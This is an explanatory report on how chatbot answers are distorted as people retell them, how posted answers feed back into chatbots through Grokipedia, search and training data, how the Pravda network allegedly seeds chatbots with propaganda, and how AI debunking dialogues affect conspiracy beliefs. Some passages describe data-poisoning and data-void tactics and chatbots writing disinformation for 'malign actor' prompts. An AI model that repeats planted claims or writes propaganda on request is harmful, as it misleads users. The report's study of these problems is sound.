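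Unlike participants in retelling chains, people online can share a story without remembering or rewriting it. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, 1,080 people retold short stories in chains of three, and another group decided whether to share the same stories. Negative content survived retelling better, and people were more willing to share it. Threatening content also survived retelling better, but people were no more willing to share it. Results from chains may therefore apply better to the captions and comments around a screenshot than to the screenshot itself.

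### When a language model does the retelling

People also ask chatbots to summarize threads, translate posts and rewrite articles, so a language model may retell an answer that another model wrote. The early experiments on this used models that companies have since replaced. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, took stories from five studies of human participants and had ChatGPT shorten them repeatedly. Like people, it favored negative, social, threatening and stereotype-consistent information. It also tended to resolve ambiguous details negatively, so that a man who "took" an old woman's bag became a thief instead of a helper. Most of the change came in the first summary, so a single request to a chatbot can be enough to change a story in these ways.

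In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, people made up more new material than ChatGPT did when retelling a story. Such invention matters as much to a rumor as forgetting does, since someone has to make up details such as an outbreak or a secret motive.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains with six models to look for "attractors," end states that different starting texts move toward. Insulting language almost vanished, whatever the starting text. The attraction was strongest with open-ended instructions such as "continue this text," and weakest when the model was asked to paraphrase the text while keeping its meaning.

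Instructions can also make a chain look more reliable than it is. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reexamined an experiment in which AI agents had passed on a rumor with little distortion. The original researchers had told the agents to be accurate, and without that instruction the message drifted significantly faster. Translation adds errors too. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that the distortion depends on which languages a message passes through and usually grows with the number of languages or models in the chain.

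The most detailed recent experiment is in Ghafouri and Ferrara's *Lost Before Translation* (2026). At each of 100 steps, they instructed Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts of a message with the next AI agent. One text was an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details they tracked survived, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. The article shrank from 195 words to about 50.

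The city's name survived in every chain of retellings, and the name of the city council survived in half of them. Quotations, percentages and hedges disappeared quickly. Half of the hedges were gone after a single retelling, and at that rate only about 6 percent would remain after four (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). The claim often survived without its hedge, so "the budget is likely to increase" could become "the budget will increase."

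The model made cautious texts sound more certain and confident texts sound less so. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from extremely cautious to absolutely sure, and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 steps they all scored about 4.4. Strong emotion faded too. The model would therefore make a cautious chatbot answer firmer and a furious post about a cover-up calmer.

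That may not make the post less persuasive. Readers found texts that had gone through the whole chain more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them. A conspiracy theory written in a moderate tone could persuade readers who would have dismissed it if it were written in capital letters.

These results come from one model and a handful of texts, and asking for "the important parts" encourages the model to cut. Hardly any real messages pass through 100 chatbots in a row. Chains in which people and chatbots take turns would be closer to real use, and Perez and colleagues list them as a subject for future research.

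### One answer, four retellings

In the invented water rumor, such changes could add up quickly. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot, "Could the water company change the chemicals because of an outbreak and not tell anyone?" The table shows how the chatbot's reply changes as it spreads from the neighborhood group to another platform.

| Version | What readers see | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's reply | "I found a state guide on water treatment but nothing about your town. Utilities sometimes switch disinfectants for a few weeks, which can cause a stronger smell. They may not always have to tell customers in advance. The usual reason is maintenance, and only your water company could confirm it." | |
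| 1. Cropped screenshot | "Utilities sometimes switch disinfectants for a few weeks, which can cause a stronger smell. They may not always have to tell customers in advance." | The question, the source, the usual reason and the admission about the town are gone. |
| 2. Neighbor's comment | "AI says they can switch the chemicals without telling us." | The hedges "sometimes" and "may not always" are gone. |
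| 3. Telegram message | "AI confirmed they switched the chemicals and told no one." | A possibility has become an event. |
| 4. Post on another platform | "They switched the chemicals to hide the outbreak." | The chatbot is gone, and there is now a motive. |

The first two steps mostly level the answer and sharpen the part about not telling customers. The last two assimilate it to the story the group already believed. The mention of the outbreak came from the resident's question, not the chatbot's reply. The screenshot left out the question, but the group still had the outbreak in mind and added it back at the end.

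An answer can change this way without anyone lying. The neighbor who wrote the second version may have thought it a fair summary. But a reader of the fourth can't tell that a chatbot was involved, and fixing the chatbot would not change that post. If someone asks for proof, another member can still share the screenshot, which seems to support the claim even though the chatbot's answer never made it.

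### Why a rumor stops spreading

People lose interest in a story, but the chain experiments assume that everyone passes it on. In the mid-1960s, the mathematicians Daryl Daley and David Kendall built a model that accounts for this loss of interest. It divides a population into the share who have not heard the rumor (x), the share who are spreading it (y) and the share who have heard it but stopped spreading it (z), which add up to 1.

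People meet at random. When a spreader meets someone who has not heard the rumor, that person becomes a spreader. When a spreader meets someone who already knows it, the rumor is no longer news and the spreader stops. If two spreaders meet, both stop. With β for how often people meet, this gives three equations:

dx/dt = −βxy

dy/dt = βxy − βy(y + z)

dz/dt = βy(y + z)

Everyone who is not in x already knows the rumor, so y + z equals 1 − x, and the second equation simplifies to dy/dt = βy(2x − 1). The number of spreaders therefore grows while more than half the population has not heard the rumor, and then falls.

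Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves dy/dx = 1/x − 2. If almost nobody knows the rumor at the start, the solution is:

y = 2(1 − x) + ln x

At the peak, when x, the share of people who haven't heard the rumor, is one half, about 31 percent of people are spreading it. The rumor ends when y, the share spreading it, returns to zero. This happens when x = e^(−2(1 − x)), or about 0.203, so about 20 percent of the population never hears the rumor.

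This result does not depend on the meeting rate β, so in the model faster communication makes a rumor reach its audience sooner but does not enlarge the audience. The audience grows if spreaders are less likely to stop when they meet someone who already knows the rumor. If they stop only half the time, the final share who never hear it, x, satisfies x = e^(−3(1 − x)) and falls from 20 percent to about 6 percent. Spreaders in a low-trust community could be less likely to stop if members welcome a familiar story as a sign of loyalty.

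The 20 percent figure is a property of the model and not a reliable estimate for a real town or platform. People do not meet at random, and many hear a rumor without believing it or passing it on. The model also treats the rumor as a fixed message, although a new detail can make an old story worth telling again. On social media, a single post can reach thousands of people at once, which requires a different calculation.

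### A small reply and an influencer's post

The simplest measure of spread online is a reproduction number, borrowed from the study of epidemics:

R = viewers per post × chance that a viewer reposts it

R is the average number of new posts that each post produces. If R is below 1, each round of posts is smaller than the last and the spread dies out. If R is above 1, the spread grows until most of the people who might care have seen the post.

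Suppose one viewer in 1,000 reposts a chatbot's answer and an ordinary user's repost gets 200 views. Each repost then leads to an average of 0.2 further reposts, so R is 0.2. A repost leads to 200 views directly, 40 from the next round of reposts, 8 from the round after that, and so on, for a total of 250.

The median Grok reply in the spring 2025 sample had 44 views. At these rates, it would average 0.044 reposts and 55 total views. If an influencer posted the same answer to 300,000 viewers, 300 of them would repost it, and it would get about 375,000 views in total.

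The influencer's post produces 300 reposts, but the answer's spread does not keep growing from person to person. The people who repost it have ordinary audiences, so R falls back to 0.2, and 80 percent of all views come from the first post. An answer can therefore become widely known with little support from the public, as long as one person with a large following shares it.

A committed community could spread an answer without any influencer. If one viewer in 100 reposts it, an ordinary post with 200 viewers leads to two more posts on average (an R of 2), and the number of new posts doubles each round. Growth is hard to notice at first because going from one post to two takes as long as going from 200 to 400. It slows when the same people keep seeing the answer, which happens sooner in a small community. Nobody has measured the repost rate for chatbot answers in such groups, so these calculations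 can only show why that rate matters.

### Who uses alternative platforms

The Pew Research Center reported in 2022 that only 6 percent of US adults regularly got news from at least one of seven alternative platforms, including Gab, Parler, Telegram and Truth Social. About two thirds of these people were Republicans or leaned Republican.

The platforms differ in ways that affect how an answer spreads. Gab, Parler and Truth Social are built much like X, with followers and reposts. Telegram is a messaging app with hundreds of millions of users, most of them outside low-trust communities. Its channels let one person broadcast to any number of subscribers, who can forward a message word for word to other groups. 4chan is an anonymous message board where users have no followers. It deletes old threads, so a claim lasts only if somebody saves or repeats it.

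*Transparency, Security, and Workplace Training & Awareness in the Age of Generative AI* (Vaishnav, Singh and Cornell, 2025) cites a 2018 study in which Savvas Zannettou and colleagues found hate speech in about 5.4 percent of posts on Gab, more than twice the rate on Twitter (now X) but less than half the rate on 4chan's politics board. The figure is old and comes from a count of hateful words, which misses coded insults and includes posts that quote a slur to object to it.

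Conspiracy theories on these platforms also cross borders. For *On the Globalization of the QAnon Conspiracy Theory Through Telegram*, Hoseini, Melo and colleagues (2021) collected 4.5 million messages from 161 QAnon groups and channels. After 2020, German was more common than English in these messages. The study predates ChatGPT. Members can now use a chatbot to translate a post in seconds, with the kinds of errors that the translation chains revealed.

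### What happens after a ban

Many people came to alternative platforms because a larger one had banned them or their community. Several studies have examined whether bans reduce the spread of false claims or just move the claims elsewhere, and their findings depend on what they measured.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) examines two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One was The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, and the other was a forum for "incels," men who resent women for not sleeping with them. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but the language of The_Donald's members became more toxic and showed more signs of radicalization.

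In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues (2021) tracked individual users and found that those who moved to Gab after Twitter or Reddit suspended them became more active and more toxic there, but had a smaller potential audience. The community as a whole could still shrink, because the members who bother to move are probably the most committed. It is hard to tell whether the ban changed them or they would have become angrier anyway.

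Shutting down a whole platform had less effect. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Apple and Google removed Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it, which took it offline for about a month. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) reports, based on web browsing records, that Parler's users made up for the loss by spending more time on similar sites.

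Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts around the same time. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) found that less misinformation circulated there afterward, including among people who had followed the suspended accounts. Many others who had shared misinformation left Twitter on their own. The researchers caution that the January 6th attack and the change of president happened in the same weeks, so the suspensions may not explain the whole decline.

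The reproduction number (R) helps explain how a ban can shrink a rumor's audience while the rumor keeps spreading in a small community. An account that drops from 2,000 viewers per post to 200 keeps the same R if the remaining viewers are ten times as likely to repost. Its posts can spread as readily as before, but they run out of new people much sooner. People outside the community are still at risk, because a claim developed there may later return to a larger platform.

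### How claims move between platforms

Claims do return from fringe communities to larger platforms. In *The Web Centipede* (2017), Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues traced links to news articles across Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They estimated how many posts on one platform were prompted by posts on another, using a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each post temporarily raises the chance of similar posts elsewhere. Reddit's The_Donald and 4chan's politics board had a surprising amount of influence for their size on the links to alternative news sites that appeared on Twitter.

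The method can show one platform influencing another when both are responding to the same outside source. If a popular podcast mentions an article and people post it on 4chan at noon and on Twitter at one o'clock, the model may attribute the Twitter posts to 4chan. Large platforms also supply most of the material, since people on small sites spend much of their time discussing what they have seen there.

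Researchers can track screenshots to some extent, even though screenshots lack the fixed address that makes links easy to follow. For *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018), Zannettou and colleagues analyzed 160 million images from Twitter, Reddit, 4chan and Gab. They gave each image a short code based on its appearance, so that near-identical images received similar codes. They found that 4chan's politics board posted a great many memes, while Reddit's The_Donald was the most efficient at spreading its memes to other sites.

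The same technique could find copies of a chatbot screenshot. It would work less well on heavily cropped copies, and it may match screenshots of different answers because they are all blocks of text on a plain background. Software that reads the text in images could tell them apart. Neither method would find the neighbor's comment or the later versions in the water example, because those contain no picture and no sentence from the original answer.

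### Truth Social's AI search

Some alternative platforms offer their own chatbots, so their users may not need to bring in answers from outside. Gab has built chatbot personas. In August 2025 Truth Social, which Trump's media company owns, introduced Truth Search AI, a tool that answers questions using Perplexity's technology.

When Axios tried it, the answers mostly cited conservative outlets, above all Fox News. Perplexity's own site drew on a wider range of sources for the same questions. Perplexity said that customers who build on its technology can choose which websites it searches. Choosing the websites slants an assistant differently from the instructions Gab gave Arya, because it limits the sources the model can use but doesn't dictate the conclusion.

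Journalists who tested the tool got some answers that contradicted Trump, including on his claim that the 2020 election was stolen. Conservative news outlets also report court rulings and economic data, so a model that summarizes their coverage can produce answers the platform's owner dislikes.

Truth Social's users might trust a correction from this tool more than the same words from Grok or a newspaper, or they might decide that Perplexity had sabotaged it. Both possibilities are guesses, because no published study has measured how often these users consult the tool, whether they believe it, or how many of its answers they post.

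### How much of the text is AI-written

Researchers can also look for chatbots in these communities by estimating how many posts a language model wrote. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for mainstream platforms in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* They trained a detector and applied it to about 2.4 million posts. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share it classified as AI-written rose from 1.77 to 37.03 percent on Medium, a blogging site, and from 2.06 to 38.95 percent on Quora, a question-and-answer site. On Reddit, where the data end in July 2024, it rose only from 1.31 to 2.45 percent.

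The January 2022 figures are probably almost all false positives, since ChatGPT did not exist yet and the detector wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 1.8 percent of human posts in tests. False positives can't explain the large increases on Medium and Quora, but they could account for much of Reddit's final figure.

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 and counted a text as AI-written only if their detection method gave at least 99 percent confidence. The highest monthly share of AI-written comments they list was 8.46 percent, in a forum for teenagers. Discussion communities used AI least, and the politics forum never exceeded 1.28 percent. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people go there to express their own views. Lowering the threshold from 99 to 95 percent doubled the overall estimate, so the true level is uncertain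 even if the differences between communities are real.

The two studies found different reader responses to AI-written text. On Medium, posts that appeared to be human-written got more likes and comments. On Reddit, La Cava and colleagues compared votes on human and AI comments in 102 combinations of community and month. AI comments did consistently better in 25 of them and human comments in one, with no consistent difference in the rest. Neither comparison accounts for the author's popularity or the exact topic, which could easily matter more than whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

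A study of 15 million news articles, cited by La Cava and colleagues, offers one hint about less reliable sources. By mid-2023, the proportion of AI-generated articles had grown by 57 percent on mainstream sites and by 474 percent on misinformation sites. These are relative increases, so a rise from 1 percent to 5.74 percent of a site's articles would count as 474 percent. The study does not cover whether readers shared those articles.

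Even a perfect detector would miss most of the posts relevant to this subject. La Cava and colleagues excluded image-only posts and any text shorter than 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words. Both rules would exclude a screenshot of a chatbot's answer with the caption "Even the AI admits it". Many of the posts they did count may reflect only a chatbot's help with grammar or wording, not the use of its answer as evidence.

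No comparable measurement covers Gab, Telegram, Truth Social or 4chan, and no study has traced chatbot answers as they move between these platforms and the large ones. A researcher would have to search images as well as text, join channels closed to outsiders, and save 4chan threads before they disappear. The hardest part would be recognizing an answer after people had retold it. In the water example, a search for posts that mention AI would find the second and third versions but not the one that blames the outbreak.

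## How posted answers return to chatbots

The invented water rumor no longer mentions a chatbot by the time it reaches another platform, but the post is still on the public web. If an assistant's search later finds the post, the group may get a second AI answer that seems to confirm the first, although both came from the same rumor.

This loop has four steps. Someone posts an answer, a search engine or web archive copies the page, an assistant draws on the copy, and a user receives a new answer containing the old claim. The assistant can draw on the copy through live search, which may take minutes, or through training, which takes months.

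### Search and training

A post can return through search only if it is public and a search engine has indexed it. It must also match the user's question well enough for the software to pass it to the model, and the model must then use the claim rather than reject it. Grok has a more direct route because it can search posts on X, including its own replies. Grok 4 came to give its surname as "MechaHitler" in much this way. A screenshot without a caption or transcription is harder to find with a text search.

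Forum posts can end up in chatbot answers. Axios' *LinkedIn is becoming a top source for AI chatbots* (2026) lists Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube among the sources that AI answers cite most. Companies that once avoided Reddit now post there, partly to influence what chatbots write about them.

For a chatbot to learn a posted claim through training, a crawler must save the page before the developer collects training data, and the page must pass the filters that remove duplicates and junk. The developer then has to train a new model, which is unlikely to learn an obscure claim from a single mention. A model is more likely to learn a claim from Wikipedia than from a forum, since developers value Wikipedia as training text. Wikipedia made up 3 percent of the weighted training mix for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025).

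Mistakes are also easier to fix when they reach a chatbot through search than through training. Deleting a page removes it from search results once the index updates, but a model that has already learned the claim may keep repeating it, without a link to show readers where it came from. Companies disclose little about their training data, so most of the evidence on the loop concerns search and citations.

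### When Grok cites Grok

The clearest documented case is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched on October 27, 2025, as an alternative to Wikipedia. xAI's chatbot, Grok, writes the articles and chooses the sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 articles, nearly the whole site, within three days of the launch for *What did Elon change?* They found 1,050 citations to conversations with Grok that users had shared through public links on X. Another 232 citations were to the @grok account, which Wikipedia did not cite.

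One of these citations is in the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. The opening section mentions that he governed in the aftermath of a 1999 dioxin contamination scandal, which had damaged trust in Belgian institutions. The source is a conversation that began with a user asking Grok, "Can you dig up some dirt on Guy Verhofstadt please?" Grok's long answer included the dioxin scandal and described the dirt as "some solid, some speculative."

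The scandal was real, and the sentence about it is mild. But the user had asked only for damaging material, and the article's text doesn't show that. A biography built from such answers would overemphasize scandal even if every statement in it were true. The request is missing from the text, like a prompt cropped out of a screenshot, but readers can still see it by following the link in the footnote.

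Triedman and Mantzarlis call this "LLM auto-citogenesis," after a comic strip about a false claim that spreads from Wikipedia to a news article, which Wikipedia then cites as proof. It was rare in Grokipedia, where about one in 40,000 citations linked to a Grok conversation. That estimate is based on the 445 citations to Wikipedia and its sister sites, which were about one in 100,000 of all citations. The count doesn't show how many of the Grok links support false statements. Triedman works part-time for a branch of the Wikimedia organization, Grokipedia's main rival, but the researchers published their data so others can check it.

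Conspiracy theories entered Grokipedia more directly, through its sources. It cited sites with very low credibility ratings 12,522 times, almost ten times as often as it cited Grok's conversations and posts combined. Its article on the "Clinton body count," a theory that the Clintons have had associates killed, cited the conspiracy site InfoWars without a warning about its reliability.

### Grokipedia a year later

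Grokipedia has more than 6 million articles, but it apparently stopped correcting them for five months in 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 34,519 pages for *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* and found no decision on any suggested edit after late April. Users kept submitting suggestions, and 13,002 were waiting by August. Archived copies of about 480 pages showed no change to the text either. At the end of September, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was rechecking some pages and processing suggestions again.

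Grokipedia still contains errors. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) describes two articles about himself. He founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, but one article also gives him the career of a dead baseball manager with the same name. He counted 32 errors in the other, which is labeled "fact-checked by Grok." Adair still thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from how well Grok finds details in obscure parts of the internet. That ability is also a risk, because those parts include people's conversations with Grok.

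By September 2026, Grokipedia was also citing itself. In an October 2026 version of their paper, Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared 1,000 Grokipedia articles on heavily edited subjects with their Wikipedia counterparts and found 269 citations to Grokipedia in 29 of its own articles, including those on Iran and Israel. When one Grokipedia article cites another, it may add no outside evidence, whereas a link to a Grok conversation at least leads to a different page with its own context.

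The researchers found no such citations in 69 articles saved in November 2025, but this is weak evidence that the habit is new. At a rate of 29 in 1,000, or 2.9 percent, a random sample of 69 articles would contain none about 13 percent of the time (0.971⁶⁹ ≈ 0.13). Tweets, forum comments and other user-generated material still made up 4.9 times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. It is unclear whether the links to Grok conversations are still there.

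Other companies' assistants cite Grokipedia too. In early 2026, the Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then the latest ChatGPT model, more than a dozen questions, and it cited Grokipedia nine times. Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* lists salaries in Iran's Basij militia and the life of the historian Richard Evans among the subjects. According to Tech Digest, the Guardian had already debunked one of the claims about Evans. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that material from the site also appeared in answers from Claude, Anthropic's assistant.

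An analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs, which DiResta and Robertson cite, found roughly 356,000 citations to Grokipedia across several AI systems by March 2026. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many. Grokipedia is therefore a minor source for chatbots, but a false statement in one of its articles could have reached chatbot users during the months when nobody could get it corrected.

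Together, these findings suggest how a slanted answer from Grok could reach ChatGPT. A user shares the answer, Grokipedia cites it, and ChatGPT cites Grokipedia. Researchers have documented each step separately, but none of these studies follows a single claim through every step.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The people whose conversations ended up in Grokipedia probably didn't plan to influence chatbots, but others may be trying to do so by filling the web with false claims for search tools and crawlers to pick up. Researchers call this "LLM grooming," and the main suspect is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites known as the Pravda network. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. It mostly republishes Russian state media, officials and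 pro-Kremlin influencers.

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. The report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, presents this as confirming a boast by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found a far lower rate.

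| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten, including smaller services such as Pi and Le Chat | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Questions | 15 false claims from the network | 13 prompts: 5 adapted from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims and 5 on details found only in Pravda stories |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.55 percent | 5 percent (21 of 416) |
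| Answers that cited a Pravda site | No overall rate reported here | 8 percent (34 of 416) |

The choice of chatbots probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the four that both teams tested repeated claims only 5 percent of the time in NewsGuard's audit, the other six would have had to average 53 percent to produce its overall rate. Easier questions don't fully explain the gap either. Even if all 21 bad answers were among the 160 that Alyukov and colleagues collected using prompts adapted from NewsGuard, the rate for those prompts would be only 13 percent.

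NewsGuard's prompts are a more likely explanation. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre describes an earlier NewsGuard audit that used three prompts for each claim. The first asked neutrally about the claim, the second assumed it was true, and the third came from a "malign actor" who openly wanted disinformation. NewsGuard seems to have done the same in 2025. Gizmodo reports 33.55 percent repetitions, 18.22 percent non-responses and 48.22 percent debunks, which correspond to 151, 82 and 217 out of 450 answers, or three answers for each of the 15 claims from each of the ten chatbots.

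If a third of the prompts asked for propaganda, a chatbot that wrote it on request but debunked the claim in every other answer would have scored 33 percent. Such a chatbot would be useful to propagandists, but its score would not show whether the Pravda network had affected its answers to ordinary users. The repetitions NewsGuard found may have been spread across all three kinds of prompt.

The teams also scored answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as repeating disinformation only if it confirmed the false claim. They accuse NewsGuard of also counting answers that mentioned a claim but flagged it as disinformation, and of not publishing all its prompts. Without those prompts and the individual answers, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from scoring and how much from the requests for propaganda.

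### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids for most of the Pravda citations they found. A data void is a subject on which a search finds little reliable material, so unreliable pages dominate the results. Researchers first used the term for ordinary search engines. When an assistant searches for a claim that no newspaper has covered, the site that made the claim may be the only match.

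The pattern of citations fits this explanation. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site. NewsGuard's prompts, which were quite specific, produced 14 citations in 160 answers, and prompts about details found only in Pravda stories produced 20 in 160. If the network's volume alone had influenced the chatbots in general, they should have cited its sites for the widely debunked claims too.

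Data voids and deliberate planting can occur together, because someone who wants to mislead chatbots could look for a void and fill it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that the Pravda network targets voids, since it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

Citations are also better evidence about search than about training, since a model that had learned a Pravda claim could repeat it without a link. Pravda claims could enter training data through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors were using Pravda sites as sources. The low overall rate of repetition suggests that the network had little effect on the four chatbots through either search or training. But the 416 answers came from only 13 prompts and were all collected on one day, so they can't rule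 out an effect on other subjects.

Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, four used it to support disinformation. About a third of the other 30 presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports." A member of a low-trust community could post such an answer as proof that the official account is in doubt, even though the answer did not endorse the false claim.

Companies have since replaced the models in both tests, so neither the 5 nor the 33 percent figure applies to current chatbots. The results of the Guardian's newer test, which did not involve Pravda, also fit the data void explanation. GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia on obscure subjects but not on well-documented ones such as the January 6 attack or HIV/AIDS. The test used few questions, so it is only weak evidence that the problem outlasted the 2025 models.

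### Why small communities may be more exposed

Rumors in small communities may be especially prone to data voids. This is an inference from how search works, since none of these studies tested such rumors. Journalists and fact-checkers have limited time and tend to choose claims that many people have seen, so a rumor about one town's water may get no article. The officials who could answer it may not know it exists. Communities also invent their own names for events and supposed plots. A member who uses such a name in a question will mostly find pages by other members, even if a good rebuttal exists under a different name.

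A void also gives each posted answer more weight. Suppose ten public pages discuss a rumor, five of them support it, and an assistant's answers reflect the pages it finds. If 100 people ask about the rumor, 50 get supportive answers and 50 get others. If members post a fifth of the supportive answers and none of the rest, they add ten pages, and 15 of 20 now support the rumor. After another 100 questions, posting at the same rate adds 15 more supportive pages, and the share rises from 75 to 86 percent. On a subject with 10,000 evenly divided pages, the first ten posts would raise the share only from 50 to 50.05 percent.

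These numbers are invented, and real assistants do not simply count pages. Search engines favor sites with good reputations, and a capable model may detect that 15 posts repeat one unsupported claim. Detection will be harder if members have reworded the claim and left out that it came from a chatbot, as in the water example, because the posts then look like separate reports from residents.

Many small communities are also hard to search. If the neighborhood group is private, a search engine can't index its posts, and an assistant that finds nothing may say so. A rumor that spreads widely, by contrast, will probably attract journalists, whose articles give assistants other sources to draw on. The loop is therefore most likely to affect rumors that are public enough for an assistant to find but too obscure for anyone outside the community to have checked.

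## Conversations that argue against conspiracy theories

Assistants can also argue people out of false beliefs. Renault and colleagues found that an AI fact check of a post made people's beliefs more accurate, but people give up a claim from a stranger's post more easily than a theory they have defended for years. Several teams have therefore tested debunking dialogues, in which an AI argues against a conspiracy theory that the participant has named. All of this evidence comes from controlled experiments, most of them with paid online volunteers in the United States.

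### The 2024 experiments

The best-known test is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), published in *Science*. Many psychologists had assumed that evidence would do little to change conspiracy beliefs because these beliefs meet emotional or social needs. The three researchers suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. People can believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard fact sheet may not address those reasons.

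Each participant went through four steps:

1. They described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them.
2. An AI model condensed their answer into one statement, and they rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain.
3. They talked for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. For some participants, chosen at random, it argued against the theory and responded to their reasons. With the rest, the control group, it discussed something unrelated.
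4. They rated the same statement again.

Studies of this kind need a control group because they usually include only people whose first rating is at least 50. Some of those people happened to give an unusually high rating the first time and would give a lower one later whatever they talked about, an effect called regression to the mean. Comparing the two groups separates this drop from the effect of the arguments.

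The debunking dialogues reduced belief by about 20 percent. At that rate, someone whose belief began at 80 out of 100 would end at about 64, still inclined to believe the theory. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and the effect was still there at two months. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not mentioned also fell slightly.

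### Errors in the data and a correction

In February 2026, the paper won a prize from the organization that publishes Science. In June, the journal attached an expression of concern, a notice warning readers of a possible problem. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan describes two faults. The screening rules in the paper did not match those in the published analysis, and an error in merging code had added rows that did not belong in the public dataset. Both could affect the results, because screening determines whose answers enter the average.

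The researchers had themselves reported the problems to Science. In September 2026, they released corrected data in which 748 people passed the screening in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The main analyses use the 2,044 who gave both belief ratings. The original number was 2,190, according to *Lessons learned*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The summary accompanying the corrected data still reports a reduction in belief of about 20 percent that lasted two months. The researchers told Science that their new results matched the old ones in direction, statistical significance and size.

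The smaller number of participants could hardly have changed the main conclusion. Before the correction, the effects in the two experiments were 16.8 and 12.3 points. Suppose the correction had only removed 146 of the 2,190 people, in equal proportions from both groups. For those 146 to account for the entire 12.3-point effect, the treated ones would have had to change by about 184 points more than the untreated ones (12.3 × 2,190 / 146), which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The actual correction also dealt with misplaced rows, so this calculation can't replace a full reanalysis.

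New experiments are better evidence than a reanalysis of the original experiment. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told a reporter that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. He also said that journals should rerun the analysis from the researchers' data and code before publishing a paper.

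### Why the arguments work

When a conversation changes someone's mind, the result alone doesn't show which part of the conversation was responsible. People may defer to a machine because it seems impartial, soften their views because it is polite and attentive, or give in because it produces so much text. To find out, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two new experiments with 2,193 people in total and changed one feature of the procedure at a time.

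The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. One version closely copied the 2024 dialogue, and seven others each differed from it in one respect.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing: a close copy of the 2024 dialogue | 10.9 |
| They warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
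| They told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| They told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| They asked for the first rating before participants explained their evidence | 10.3 |
| They left the participant's own evidence out of the rated statement | 13.3 |
| They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker. In it, the AI still said the theory was false, but used stories, analogies and emotional appeals. It often asked participants to think of people the events had hurt, such as the victims of 9/11. It made less than one specific factual claim per conversation on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The AI built just as much rapport as it did in the standard version, so rapport can't be what made the standard version effective.

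Telling the AI to avoid evidence also removed its sources and made it less precise, so we can't tell which of these changes mattered most. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points between versions, so warning people that the AI was meant to persuade them might have weakened the effect by a few points without showing up in the results. The experiment also had no control group, so part of every fall in the table, including the 3.8 points, could be regression to the mean.

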